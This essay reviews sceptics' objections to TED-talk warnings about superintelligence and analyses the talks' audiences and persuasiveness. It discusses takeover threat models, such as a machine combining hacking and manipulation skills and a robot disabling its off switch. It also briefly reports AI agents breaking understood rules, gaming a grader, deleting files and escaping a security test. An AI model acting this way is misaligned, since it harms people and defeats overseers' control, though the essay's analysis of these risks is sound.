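Ng's timeline has held up worst. He thought dangerous machines might be thousands of years away and that nobody could do useful work on them. No AI has turned evil in the way he mocked, but eleven years later British government testers were measuring how often AI models broke rules they had understood. Much else in his interview has held up well. He said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and the design behind today's chatbots dates from 2017. He also expected machines to produce moves that looked like "sparks of brilliance" because nobody could tell how they had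 found them. A year after the interview, AlphaGo played such a move against Lee Sedol.

The fellows Etzioni surveyed have been right so far. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and by the end of March 2026 no machine could beat the best human brains in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills. But Etzioni's horizon was too short, since few people who follow AI in 2026 would say that 2041 is too far away to think about.

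The researchers surveyed by Grace and her colleagues predicted some near-term developments well. They expected machines to be able to write a high-school essay by 2026, and chatbots could do so several years before then. Their predictions about their own work were much worse. Their median estimate for when the job of AI researcher would be fully automated was 80 years away among Europeans, 109 among Asians and 124 among North Americans. Machines have not taken over that job, but if METR is right, they were already speeding it up considerably ten years after the survey.

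Bostrom's admission that nobody really knows has held up better than any date the speakers gave. The dates he gave, 2040 or 2050, and Tegmark's "within decades" still look reasonable, though they may prove too late. Harris's argument about timing is as good as it was, but his 50 years now seems long.

In 2020 Etzioni published a list of signs that would warn people AGI was coming, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*. The list included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. He thought it would be too late for a warning by the time a machine passed the full Turing test. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, language models solve the pronoun puzzles, and chatbots have passed some versions of the Turing test itself. Either AGI is close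 or these were poor warning signs, and better ones may be hard to find. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

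## Why did sceptics reject the warnings?

Ng, Etzioni and Brooks thought superintelligence was too far away to worry about. Other sceptics thought the warnings were wrong regardless of when it might arrive. One of them, Grady Booch, called such fears "unfounded" in his talk at a TED event, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, and said that Bostrom, Musk and Hawking were "fundamentally wrong". His talk came about two months before Russell's. It was online by 17 February 2017, the date of a notice in Complexity Digest (*Don’t fear superintelligent AI*, 2017).

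### Grady Booch and HAL

Booch is a software engineer at IBM who spoke at TED@IBM, an event TED held with the company. IBM was selling AI at the time, so he wasn't neutral, but he did build the kind of system he was talking about. He was working on NASA's planned mission to Mars and wanted to put mission control inside the spacecraft, because a radio signal takes 13 minutes on average to reach Mars, too long for controllers in Houston to help in an emergency. That meant building "something very much like a HAL", the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but one that wouldn't kill its crew.

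Grady Booch said he did not fear superintelligent AI because engineers now teach AI systems instead of programming them. To teach a system to recognise flowers, he said, he shows it thousands of flowers he likes. To make a legal assistant, he would teach it a body of law, and it would also learn "the sense of mercy and justice" in that law. He trusted a machine taught this way at least as much as a well-trained person.

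Booch was right that developers teach their machines, but a machine can learn from thousands of judgments what judges call mercy without becoming merciful. The AI models that British government testers examined in 2026 could recognise a rule and still break it. Developers also pass on whatever is in the material they teach from, and plenty of old law is neither merciful nor just.

Booch partly conceded that giving machines values was an unsolved problem. He went through a list of things machines might do and answered "yes" to most, but of "an ethical and moral foundation" he said, "This we must learn how to do." Bostrom would have agreed. Less than a minute later, Booch said he didn't fear such an AI because it would eventually embody "some of our values". But an AI could embody some of our values and still harm us, just as a machine that made gold for King Midas could harm him.

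Booch also argued that "super knowing is very different than super doing". He said HAL could threaten the crew only because it controlled everything on the ship, and a superintelligence would need the same control over the whole world. He said this would not happen because nobody is building machines that control the weather, the tides or "capricious, chaotic humans".

This is a good objection to Harris, who moved from fast thinking to total victory in a few sentences. But it overstates how much access a machine would need, which is only enough to carry out its own plan. Humans took over the gorillas' forests without controlling the tides. People also give machines access because it is useful. For his Mars project, Booch was designing something like HAL to do mission control's job because people on Earth would be too slow, though he said HAL was dangerous because it commanded the whole ship.

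He was not worried about a lone criminal with a powerful AI, because training one costs far more than an individual can afford. That is still true, but anyone can download some finished models and modify them for much less.

Booch's last reason was that "we can always unplug them", though he joked that no one should tell Siri. Russell gave a good answer two months later when he described a robot that disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Booch's joke also undercuts his point, since there would be no need to keep the plan from Siri unless Siri might do something about it. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL discovers that the astronauts mean to disconnect it by reading their lips, which Booch had listed among the things machines could already do. HAL kills four of the five people on board before the survivor disconnects it.

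### What Booch thought Bostrom had said

According to Booch, Bostrom's basic argument was that machines would develop an "insatiable thirst for information", perhaps learn how to learn, and eventually discover that they had goals contrary to human needs.

Bostrom actually argues that people give the machine its goal at the start, so it doesn't discover one for itself. It seeks information only as a means to that goal, like the machine in his TED talk that turns the planet into a computer.

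This mistake makes Booch's remedy look better than it is. Careful teaching might prevent a well-trained machine from later going wrong, but Bostrom's machine does exactly what it learned to do, and what it learned is the problem. *Turbo-Charging the Mind*, a 2017 post on the blog of the radio programme Philosophy Talk, summarised Booch's case and asked readers whether he was too optimistic. He was, mainly because he assumed that ordinary training would take care of an unsolved problem.

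### Kevin Kelly's five assumptions

In April 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, published a more ambitious attack, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", in the online magazine Backchannel. According to Boom Management, a Dutch business site, he was responding to warnings from Hawking, Musk, Gates, Tegmark and Harris. Kelly considered belief in AI overtaking people "more akin to a religious belief" than to a scientific theory, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly* (2017).

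Kelly said belief in superintelligence rested on five assumptions, and he replied to each. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), lists the assumptions and his replies. It argues that superintelligence could exist even if all his replies are right, because a machine "only needs to outperform us". The last column of the table covers whether the danger would also remain if they were right.

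| Assumption | Kelly's reply | What the danger requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI is getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Continued progress, at any rate, in skills that give power |
| AI will be a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds aren't general-purpose, and AIs won't be either | Enough different skills to carry out a plan |
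| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how well we can imitate human thought | Nothing, since the machine need not think like a person |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite | A limit some way above the human level |
| Superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | The ability to win a conflict with people, which is a different thing |

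The fifth assumption is more common among people who hope for superintelligence than among people who fear it. But Kelly's reply also applies to Harris's claim that a fast machine would do 20,000 years of research in a week.

Kelly claimed that intelligence is not a single scale. The Princeton author answered that baseball ability isn't one either, since a centre fielder has to run, throw, and hit both accurately and with power. But every professional is far better than the author at all of those things, and in that case "better" has a clear meaning. A commenter replied that everyone knows which skills make a good centre fielder, but nobody has such a list for intelligence.

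A machine could be dangerous without being better than people at everything, though. In April 2026, Anthropic kept a model from general release because of one skill, finding flaws in software.

Uneven skills can also protect people for a time. Bostrom's book lists six skills a machine would need to take over the world, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. Suppose a plan needs all six, and the machine has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of five and a 10% chance at the sixth. The plan then has about a 10% chance of success. If one upgrade raises the weak skill to 99%, the plan's chance rises to about 94%. On Kelly's own view of intelligence, a machine could remain fairly harmless through years of impressive progress and become dangerous after one more improvement.

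The skills of AI models have mostly risen together. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander (2026) pointed out that the models best at translating languages are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in each. He also cited studies that found a general factor of intelligence in rats, primates and birds. The comparison between models may show only that each generation had more data and computing power than the last, much as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age. But Alexander's argument requires little more than this broad improvement between generations. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and he saw no reason for progress to stop just short of human intelligence.

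### An idea that catches clever people

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski compared the belief to religion before Kelly did, in an October 2016 talk in Zagreb called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He accepted that minds much more intelligent than ours are possible, but attacked the belief both by arguing against it and by examining the people who hold it.

Some of his inside arguments were about motivation. The cleverest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*, so he saw no reason to assume that an intelligent machine would want to improve itself, let alone conquer the galaxy. But nobody was training the roommate, whereas companies train AI agents to keep working until they finish the job and have no use for agents that play games instead.

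Cegłowski also doubted that a machine could make itself cleverer. No surgeon can find the part of the brain that is good at surgery and repeatedly operate on it. He thought an AI might be as interconnected as a brain, with no obvious part to adjust, because it is made by training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data. He described the technology well, but an AI doesn't have to operate on itself. It can help build the next model, as human engineers do, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has already begun.

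His better point was that intelligence belongs to a civilisation as much as to a single mind. He said that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip. A superintelligence would also depend on factories and suppliers, but unlike the stranded designers, it could order from them.

To make the outside argument, he asked his audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if they answer every question brilliantly, he argued, you shouldn't join them, because everything else you know indicates that they're a cult.

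Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 strange claims of this kind is true, that a true one always comes with a case you can't refute, and that clever believers can also produce such a case for one false claim in three. Hearing an irrefutable case then raises the chance that the claim is true from 1% to about 3%. Cegłowski was therefore right that a brilliant argument should move a listener only a little. But a 3% chance of human extinction would be frightening, and evidence that doesn't depend on eloquence could raise or lower it a lot.

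In 2016 there was hardly any such evidence. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", enjoyable to think about but impossible to test by experiment "given our current technology". His criticism was fair, but experiments like the one on o3 and its grader have since become possible.

The outside view also favours sceptics less than it did. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. A good record of predicting what machines can do is a reason to stop dismissing the believers as cultists, though it doesn't make them right about what goals machines will have. Cegłowski's talk still has admirers, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended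 it almost ten years after he gave it.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, had made the religious comparison in a 2014 conversation for Edge. He argued that when people treat AI as a new being, they overlook the people whose work went into it, such as the translators whose texts train translation software, and give more power to the companies that own it. In *Why I Don’t Worry About a Super AI*, Kelly, who was also a sceptic, counted Lanier among the people who had raised an alarm and relied too much on fear.

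Harris made it easier for critics to call the fear of AI religious when he ended his talk with "some sort of god", and critics still make that charge. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology's "prophets", who say that a "God-like" machine is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. But a fear can resemble a religious one and still be correct, just as floods happen even though many religions have stories about them. Lanier's question about who benefits is a better reason for suspicion, particularly when a company warns about something it is selling. It is a weaker reason to doubt Bostrom and Russell, who weren't selling AI.

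### Evil robots and obedient ones

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, wrote a column for *Scientific American* titled "Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet". He left out the "yet" in a longer article for his own magazine, where he argued that an "evil" machine would need traits like vengefulness that no programmer would bother to include, and that a machine without feelings couldn't want anything. He also expected progress to be gradual enough for people to see trouble coming.

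In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, a reply in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2017) objected that no serious expert was worried about evil machines. A superintelligent AI could do harm without malice, just as a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open will wreck a city without feeling anything. Torres was right, and all four TED speakers had said that malice wasn't the problem.

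Torres was less convincing about how closely a machine's values have to match ours. Torres wrote that getting them 90% right may not be enough, because dialling nine of the ten digits in a phone number correctly doesn't reach somebody who is 90% like the person you wanted. But that is because telephone companies don't give similar numbers to similar people. A recipe with one ingredient slightly wrong usually still makes dinner. Nobody knows whether a small error in a superintelligence's values would matter as much as a wrong digit, and Harris's claim about the "slightest divergence" depends on the answer.

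Shermer had quoted the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that stories of robot takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker developed the objection in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Popular Science published an adapted extract, *We're told to fear robots*. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. He pointed out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and carry off cattle. Like LeCun and Zador, he attributed the human drive to dominate to evolution. He thought a designed machine could be as obliging as the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

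Like Pinker, Bostrom separates intelligence from goals, in what he calls the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concluded that a clever machine need not want power, and Bostrom concluded that it need not want what is good for us. Both conclusions follow from the premise, but the two men disagree because Bostrom thinks most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and resist interference. Pinker's comparison with jet planes doesn't address that claim, because a plane has no goals of its own.

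Pinker thought the King Midas stories were self-refuting. In them, people are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but "moronic" enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and the AI can rewire brains yet blunders over a simple instruction. He argued that understanding what a speaker means is part of intelligence, not an optional extra that engineers might forget.

Chatbots have proved him right about understanding instructions, but his two arguments conflict. If goals are separate from intelligence, a system could understand an instruction without having the goal of following it. As for testing, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a security test.

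Pinker also got some facts wrong. He knew of no projects to build AGI and thought the idea "barely coherent", although DeepMind and OpenAI were both already trying to build it. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that the leading companies' stated goal is AI that can do anything a human can.

The extract's argument about manufacturing delays has aged much better. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster chip for itself but then needs a factory to make it, with power, filters, airlocks and materials from all over the world. Harris's fast researchers would face the same delay.

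### Does the worry distract from real problems?

Booch called worrying about superintelligence "a dangerous distraction" from the problems computing already brings. He listed how to organise society when less human labour is needed, along with more hopeful goals: spreading education, improving healthcare and reaching the stars. Harris, who had warned about superintelligence, had also raised the labour question eight months before Booch's talk went online, so the worry had not distracted him from that problem.

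Cegłowski's more serious concerns were surveillance, people using machines to exploit one another, and carelessness that puts immoral behaviour into automated systems. He compared the industry to atomic scientists so absorbed in whether their test would set fire to the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. But in reality, a few physicists did the calculation about the atmosphere, which took little effort and didn't stop others from worrying about the bomb.

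Some work addresses both current problems and the risk of superintelligence. Tests for cheating can help fix a current AI agent that deletes another team's files, and can also be used to study what Bostrom feared. The Asilomar principles cover autonomous weapons and the sharing of wealth as well as superintelligence. The objection that the warnings distract from current problems is stronger in politics, where a parliament has time for only a few AI laws, and a company may prefer a question about the distant future to one about its current product.

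In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, Cal Newport says he fears companies that believe in superintelligence, not superintelligence itself. He thinks nobody knows how to build it and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He compares OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face attack to putting a fleet of experimental cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest.

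### The sceptics in 2026

Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", which fits the incidents so far. His claim that the companies are "many, many key technical innovations away" is harder to reconcile with the pace of progress. One reader replied that the best models had gone from scoring 2% or less on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, to solving it completely within the year. Newport also dismisses self-improving AI as an old futurist trope, but METR's findings suggest that it is more than that.

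Pinker hasn't changed his mind either. In September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but repeated that most of the disaster scenarios were "preposterous", starting with the machine that turns our bodies into paperclips. Alexander then reviewed Pinker's record. He recalled that in 2022 the two had argued about a model that couldn't add one trophy to two, and that Pinker had doubted bigger models would fix such mistakes. Bigger models did later fix them.

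Alexander's side also has a forecast to defend. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Alexander and his co-authors gave 2027 as the most likely year, with medians somewhat later. Four days after the essay, Pinker was a guest on Shermer's podcast, and the episode notes, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), begin with whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. In October, the AI veteran Jerry Kaplan argued against the pessimists in an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026).

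Other sceptics no longer claim that AI can't do much, but keep Booch's distinction between knowing and doing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compared it to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and hold back its effects, as clinical trials do with new drugs.

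They also doubt that success on tasks with a checkable answer carries over to open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Of the sceptical positions, this one best fits the uneven abilities of AI in 2026.

But the obstacles that slow a new drug don't slow every kind of harm. Someone who releases a dangerous virus or breaks into a power company's computers doesn't wait for a regulator's approval. Kapoor and his co-authors want society to become more resilient, and they treat alignment as only one of several defences. That is sensible for attacks people can recover from, but it would help much less against a superintelligence that could prevent recovery.

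Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, thinks their best arguments are about how fast and how much AI will change the world, not the direction of that change, and he says none of them is decisive. Even Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, wants outsiders to intervene because he doesn't trust the companies to behave reasonably. Many people who believe in superintelligence also want outsiders to intervene.

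## How many people watched, and did the talks change minds?

By January 2020, people had played Grady Booch's reassuring talk on TED.com almost twice as often as Stuart Russell's warning. But they had played the earlier warnings by Sam Harris and Nick Bostrom much more often than either.

The older figures in the table come from an archive of TED's pages, which covers Harris, Bostrom, Booch, Russell and Tegmark. The archive stopped updating in January 2020, and some of its figures may be older. The two later TED.com figures come from Harris's page and a copy of Tegmark's. The YouTube figures are less certain. They appeared in June 2026 on Glasp, a site that summarises videos, but Glasp may have copied the numbers for Harris and Bostrom some time earlier.

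| Speaker | Platform | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | TED.com | By January 2020 | 5,024,015 |
| Harris | TED.com | May 2024 | 6,197,515 |
| Harris | YouTube | By June 2026 | 3.7 million |
| Bostrom | TED.com | By January 2020 | 4,632,705 |
| Bostrom | YouTube | By June 2026 | 2.7 million |
| Booch | TED.com | By January 2020 | 2,866,438 |
| Russell | TED.com | By January 2020 | 1,465,832 |
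| Tegmark | TED.com | By January 2020 | 1,409,007 |
| Tegmark | TED.com | June 2026 | 1,663,696 |

The four warnings had about 12.5 million plays between them by January 2020, and Harris and Bostrom accounted for 77% of those.

Interest came early and then faded. Tegmark's talk collected 1.4 million plays in its first year and a half, but only about 255,000 more in the next six years or so. ChatGPT's release during that second period didn't bring many people back to the talk, at least on TED.com. Harris's talk slowed down too, from five million plays in just over three years to 1.2 million in the following four.

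### What the counts measure

Harris's talk has nearly ten million views if the counts on TED.com and YouTube are separate, but closer to six million if the TED.com count already includes YouTube. TED has sometimes combined views from several platforms. Spread Positive Awareness' *The 20 most popular TED Talks* (2014) reposts a ranking for which TED added up TED.com, YouTube, iTunes, Hulu, downloads and players embedded in other websites. Either way, YouTube supplied more than a third of Harris's views. In 2011 it supplied only 14% of all TED views, according to Tubefilter's *TED Talks Gets 500 Million Views in 5 Years* (2011).

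All these figures show how many times viewers started a talk. A person who stops after a minute counts as much as one who watches to the end. Someone who watches three times can count three times, but a teacher who shows the talk to thirty students adds only one.

TED used to label the number "total views", as on the original page for Russell's talk. Harris's page still used "views" in May 2024, but Tegmark's page used "plays" by June 2026, and TED now ranks its "most played" talks. "Plays" is more accurate, but the new label doesn't necessarily mean that TED counts differently.

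According to YouTube (2026), views have been counted from the first frame since 24 August, even if the video starts only because a cursor is resting on it. Before that, a person had to click on the video or watch past the first few seconds, which the company now calls an "engaged view". PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* predicted that public counters would rise while the numbers that determine payments stayed the same. The YouTube figures in the table are from before the change, so comparing them with today's counter can't show that the talks have become popular again.

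Some people only heard the talks. The podcast *TED Talks Daily* released Russell's talk on 15 May 2017 and Tegmark's on 13 June 2018, and NPR's *TED Radio Hour* featured Harris. The view counts may not include these listeners.

### Were these big audiences for TED?

By TED's standards, Harris and Bostrom had large audiences, while Russell and Tegmark had fairly ordinary ones. BigML's *Predicting TED Talks Popularity* (2017) covers 2,550 talks, with views ranging from 50,000 to more than 47 million and a median of about one million. NYC Data Science Academy's *A Data Analysis of TED* covers about 4,500 videos and gives a median of 1.2 million. Older talks have had longer to collect views, but the Academy's *Observations from TED Talks* found that the spread of views per talk hardly changed between 2006 and 2017, so the median is a reasonable benchmark for talks from these years.

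By January 2020, Harris's talk had about four times that later median and Bostrom's had nearly as many views. Booch's had more than twice the median, and Russell's and Tegmark's were about 20% above it. On YouTube, TED's 5,876 videos had an average of about 556,000 views in November, according to vidIQ (2026). Harris's talk had nearly seven times the average and Bostrom's had nearly five times. A few very popular videos raise the average, so most TED videos must be even further behind these two talks than the average suggests.

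TED's biggest hits are about other subjects. Tim Urban's 2016 talk on procrastination had 66.9 million views by 2023, more than ten times Harris's figure, according to *Os TEDs campeões de audiência de todos os tempos*, a list from the Brazilian business school Insper. Urban had written a long and popular article on superintelligence the year before his talk.

Bostrom's reputation doesn't explain the size of his audience either. His 2005 TED talk had 1,046,823 views on TED.com in April 2024, while his talk on machines had more than four times as many by April 2020.

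### Did viewers find the talks persuasive?

TED.com once let viewers describe a talk by choosing from 14 words, including "persuasive", "unconvincing" and "long-winded". Miller (2018) collected these ratings up to the end of April 2018, shortly before Tegmark's talk went online. He ranked talks by how many people had called them persuasive, in total, per view and per day since publication. The talks by Bostrom, Harris, Russell and Booch aren't in the top ten on any of these measures.

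The winners were Ken Robinson's talk on schools, which had far more views than most talks, Dan Gross's on gun violence, and Wendy Suzuki's on exercise. But a warning about technology could also do well, and Zeynep Tufekci's "We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads" came tenth on the daily measure. She described AI that companies already used to influence people, so her audience could check much of her argument against what they saw on their own phones.

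Missing the top ten is weak evidence, because any of the four talks could have ranked just below it or much lower. The "persuasive" rating also doesn't reliably measure whether a talk changed minds. Viewers who already agreed with Harris could call him persuasive, and someone whose opinion he had changed might have chosen "fascinating" instead.

### Experiments with similar messages

No published experiment seems to have tested any of the four talks on viewers. The closest was in April 2023, when the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of the danger from AI, tested a CNN interview with Russell. The interview was one of seven news items. The nonprofit showed each item to 50 Americans, 350 in all, and asked them the same questions before and after.

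After the interview, 48% of Russell's viewers ranked AI higher among possible causes of human extinction or mentioned it for the first time. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose by about nine percentage points, and their concern rose by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But the median estimate moved much less than the medians for some other items, so a few people who changed their answers a lot may account for much of the average increase.

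Only 50 people watched each item, so 48% is 24 people, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. An item from *The Economist* came first with 52%, or two more people.

Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes a first round with 500 American and Dutch participants. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos worked better than articles. A CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning did especially well. One commenter attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius, and another to how smoothly the writer James Barrat speaks in the clip. Harris is also a smooth speaker, and Russell has the stronger reputation in AI, so it would be useful to know which commenter was right.

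These effects may be overestimates. Neither round had a control group, and people who are asked how likely AI is to kill everybody, shown a video about that risk and then asked again can guess what answer the researchers hope for. Participants answered the second set of questions straight after the video, and the Observatory didn't investigate how long the effect lasted. They came from Prolific, a website for recruiting survey respondents, and one commenter warned that its users are more liberal and better educated than the public.

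A rougher poll produced a much smaller effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how Nathan Young and a colleague gave about 570 Americans one short written argument each, and asked them before and after reading it how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or take away most of its power. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

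This poll did have a control, an irrelevant argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. The pollsters presented it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity. It was among the worst of the eleven arguments at raising people's estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. This is another reason not to rely on TED's "persuasive" ratings, since people may call an argument compelling when it has nothing to do with the conclusion.

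AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes two arguments similar to those in the TED talks. One, about competent machines with bad goals, is close to Bostrom's. The other, the "second species" argument, is similar to Russell's gorilla argument. Both raised estimates of the risk less than arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, for example because people build catastrophic tools or because everything happens too fast.

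An appeal to expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. One reader suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because the ones mentioned put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while the average participant had started at 24%.

The first, small round produced the result least favorable to the speakers. AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A TED speaker speaks alone and chooses which objections to mention, so even if the talks did make viewers more worried, the effect might not have lasted through a debate with Booch.

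Longer discussion doesn't necessarily change minds more, at least among people with firm opinions. When sceptical and worried forecasters discussed their disagreement online and on video calls throughout a project, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments.

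### Worried enough to act?

Harris complained at the start of his talk that people can accept that AI might cause extinction and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports him. The study tested messages on 1,063 people to see which could mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper's explanations include that people are reluctant to think about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives.

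If that is right, Harris's brief passage on unemployment and inequality was probably more likely to move people than the rest of his talk, and he has since come to a similar view. But a talk can have purposes other than mobilising the public. One that doesn't move most people could still be worth giving if it persuades a few who go on to do the research.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This correlation may mean that explaining the ideas persuades people, but it could also arise because experts who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

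### Public awareness before and after ChatGPT

The Observatory has also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, in a question that didn't mention AI. In December 2022, 6.9% of respondents listed AI. It was still an uncommon answer, although Harris's talk had been online for six years and Bostrom's for more than seven.

The figure was 12.3% by April 2023, in the round that included Russell's interview. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%. Part of the rise could be due to a change in the sample, from a mix of American and Dutch participants to Americans only. The Observatory attributes the rise to news coverage after the release of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of participants in each survey had heard of. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a share of 24% in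 a later survey of 300 people.

A chatbot that people could try for themselves probably did more to change minds in five months than the talks had done in years, but this comparison isn't a fair test of the talks. Even if each of the first five million plays of Harris's talk had come from a different American, he would have reached about 1.5% of the country, and an effect on so few people would hardly show up in a survey of this size.

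### Courses, careers and policy

Teachers also use the talks. *Safer AI*, a unit in an open course from the Dutch university TU Delft, consists of Russell's talk. Tegmark's is on Oxford University Press' *Empowerment and Technology*, a page for students using the public speaking textbook *Practically Speaking*, so they may be studying how he talks rather than whether he is right. Most TED talks appear on at least one online syllabus, so these two examples don't make Russell or Tegmark unusual.

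Careers are harder to trace to a talk. A researcher who credits Bostrom with bringing her into the field may mean his book *Superintelligence*, which came out nine months before he spoke at TED. Tegmark also reached many of the same people through a book, and Harris through a podcast. To separate these influences, a survey would have to ask researchers what they came across first and whether they would have joined the field anyway.

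When Tegmark, one of the speakers, returned to TED in 2023, he said he was surprised that governments had still not introduced any meaningful regulation of AI companies.

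## Did the format turn the arguments into slogans?

Someone who hears an eighteen-minute talk once will probably remember a line or two. TED's critics think the format encourages speakers to aim for memorable lines. Three of the best-known critics had spoken at TED events themselves.

The technology writer Evgeny Morozov spoke at TEDGlobal in Oxford in 2009 and attacked TED three years later, though he was still grateful for the audience it had given him. In The New Republic's *The Naked and the TED*, he complained that "the TED ideal of thought is the ideal of the 'takeaway'". He wrote that books become talks and talks become memes, until any depth disappears. He also thought TED made political problems look technical, for example by treating climate change as a matter of more efficient production when he believed it needed an agreement to limit production.

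Benjamin Bratton, a professor of visual arts in San Diego, criticized TED in a talk at a local TEDx event, which The Guardian published as *We need to talk about TED* (2013). He said an astrophysicist friend gave a clear presentation to a potential donor, who turned him down for not being inspiring and advised him to be more like the journalist Malcolm Gladwell. Bratton called TED "middlebrow megachurch infotainment" and compared its talks to placebos, because people who feel better about a problem may do less to solve it. He refused to end his own talk with a simple takeaway.

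Oscar Schwartz gave a TEDx talk in Sydney about poetry written by computers. A Swiss university then invited him to be its expert on creative AI, and didn't mind when he said he wasn't one. In his essay for The Drift, *What Was the TED Talk?*, he called the TED style "the inspiresting", a mixture of interesting and inspiring. In his example, robots are interesting, and using them to eat rubbish in Nairobi is inspiring. He called TED's archive "a graveyard of ideas", full of futures that never arrived.

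### Compared to what?

Chris Anderson answered Bratton nine days later in the Guardian article *TED isn't a recipe for 'civilisational disaster'* (2014). He wrote that critics should ask "compared to what?" before asking whether TED talks make people stupider. He doubted that people who skipped a talk would read a scientific paper instead. In his view, a talk can't replace a book, but it can make someone want to know more. He admitted that a speaker might "over-promise or leave out key caveats".

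Anderson also pointed out that Martin Luther King needed only sixteen minutes for "I have a dream", and Lincoln far less for the Gettysburg Address. These are poor examples, because neither man was explaining an unfamiliar theory to people who might doubt every step. A better argument compares the short talk with what its viewers would otherwise have read. Bostrom's book is long and dense, and most of the people who watched his talk, which has millions of plays, have probably never opened it. They gain from a short version as long as it doesn't mislead them.

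Open Culture's *Benjamin Bratton Explains What's Wrong with TED Talks* (2014) agreed with much of Bratton's description but doubted that TED changes what scholars choose to work on. These talks support that doubt, since Bostrom's book, Russell's theorem and Tegmark's book were all published before the talks about them.

### Do the complaints fit these four talks?

None of the three critics mentioned these talks. Morozov and Bratton wrote before the talks were given. Schwartz discussed TED2015, where Bostrom spoke, but his examples were Bill Gates on pandemics, Monica Lewinsky on online bullying and a Google engineer on driverless cars. The speakers' opponents, such as Booch, Kelly and Pinker, mostly said that the arguments were wrong rather than too short.

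Parts of the general complaint about TED talks don't fit these talks well. Bratton thought the typical talk was a personal story of sudden insight, but none of these talks is. Places Journal's *TEDification versus Edification* lists "Pollyanna-ish optimism" first among the features of a TED talk, but Harris began by promising something terrifying. Tegmark's "age of amazement" comes closest to that optimism.

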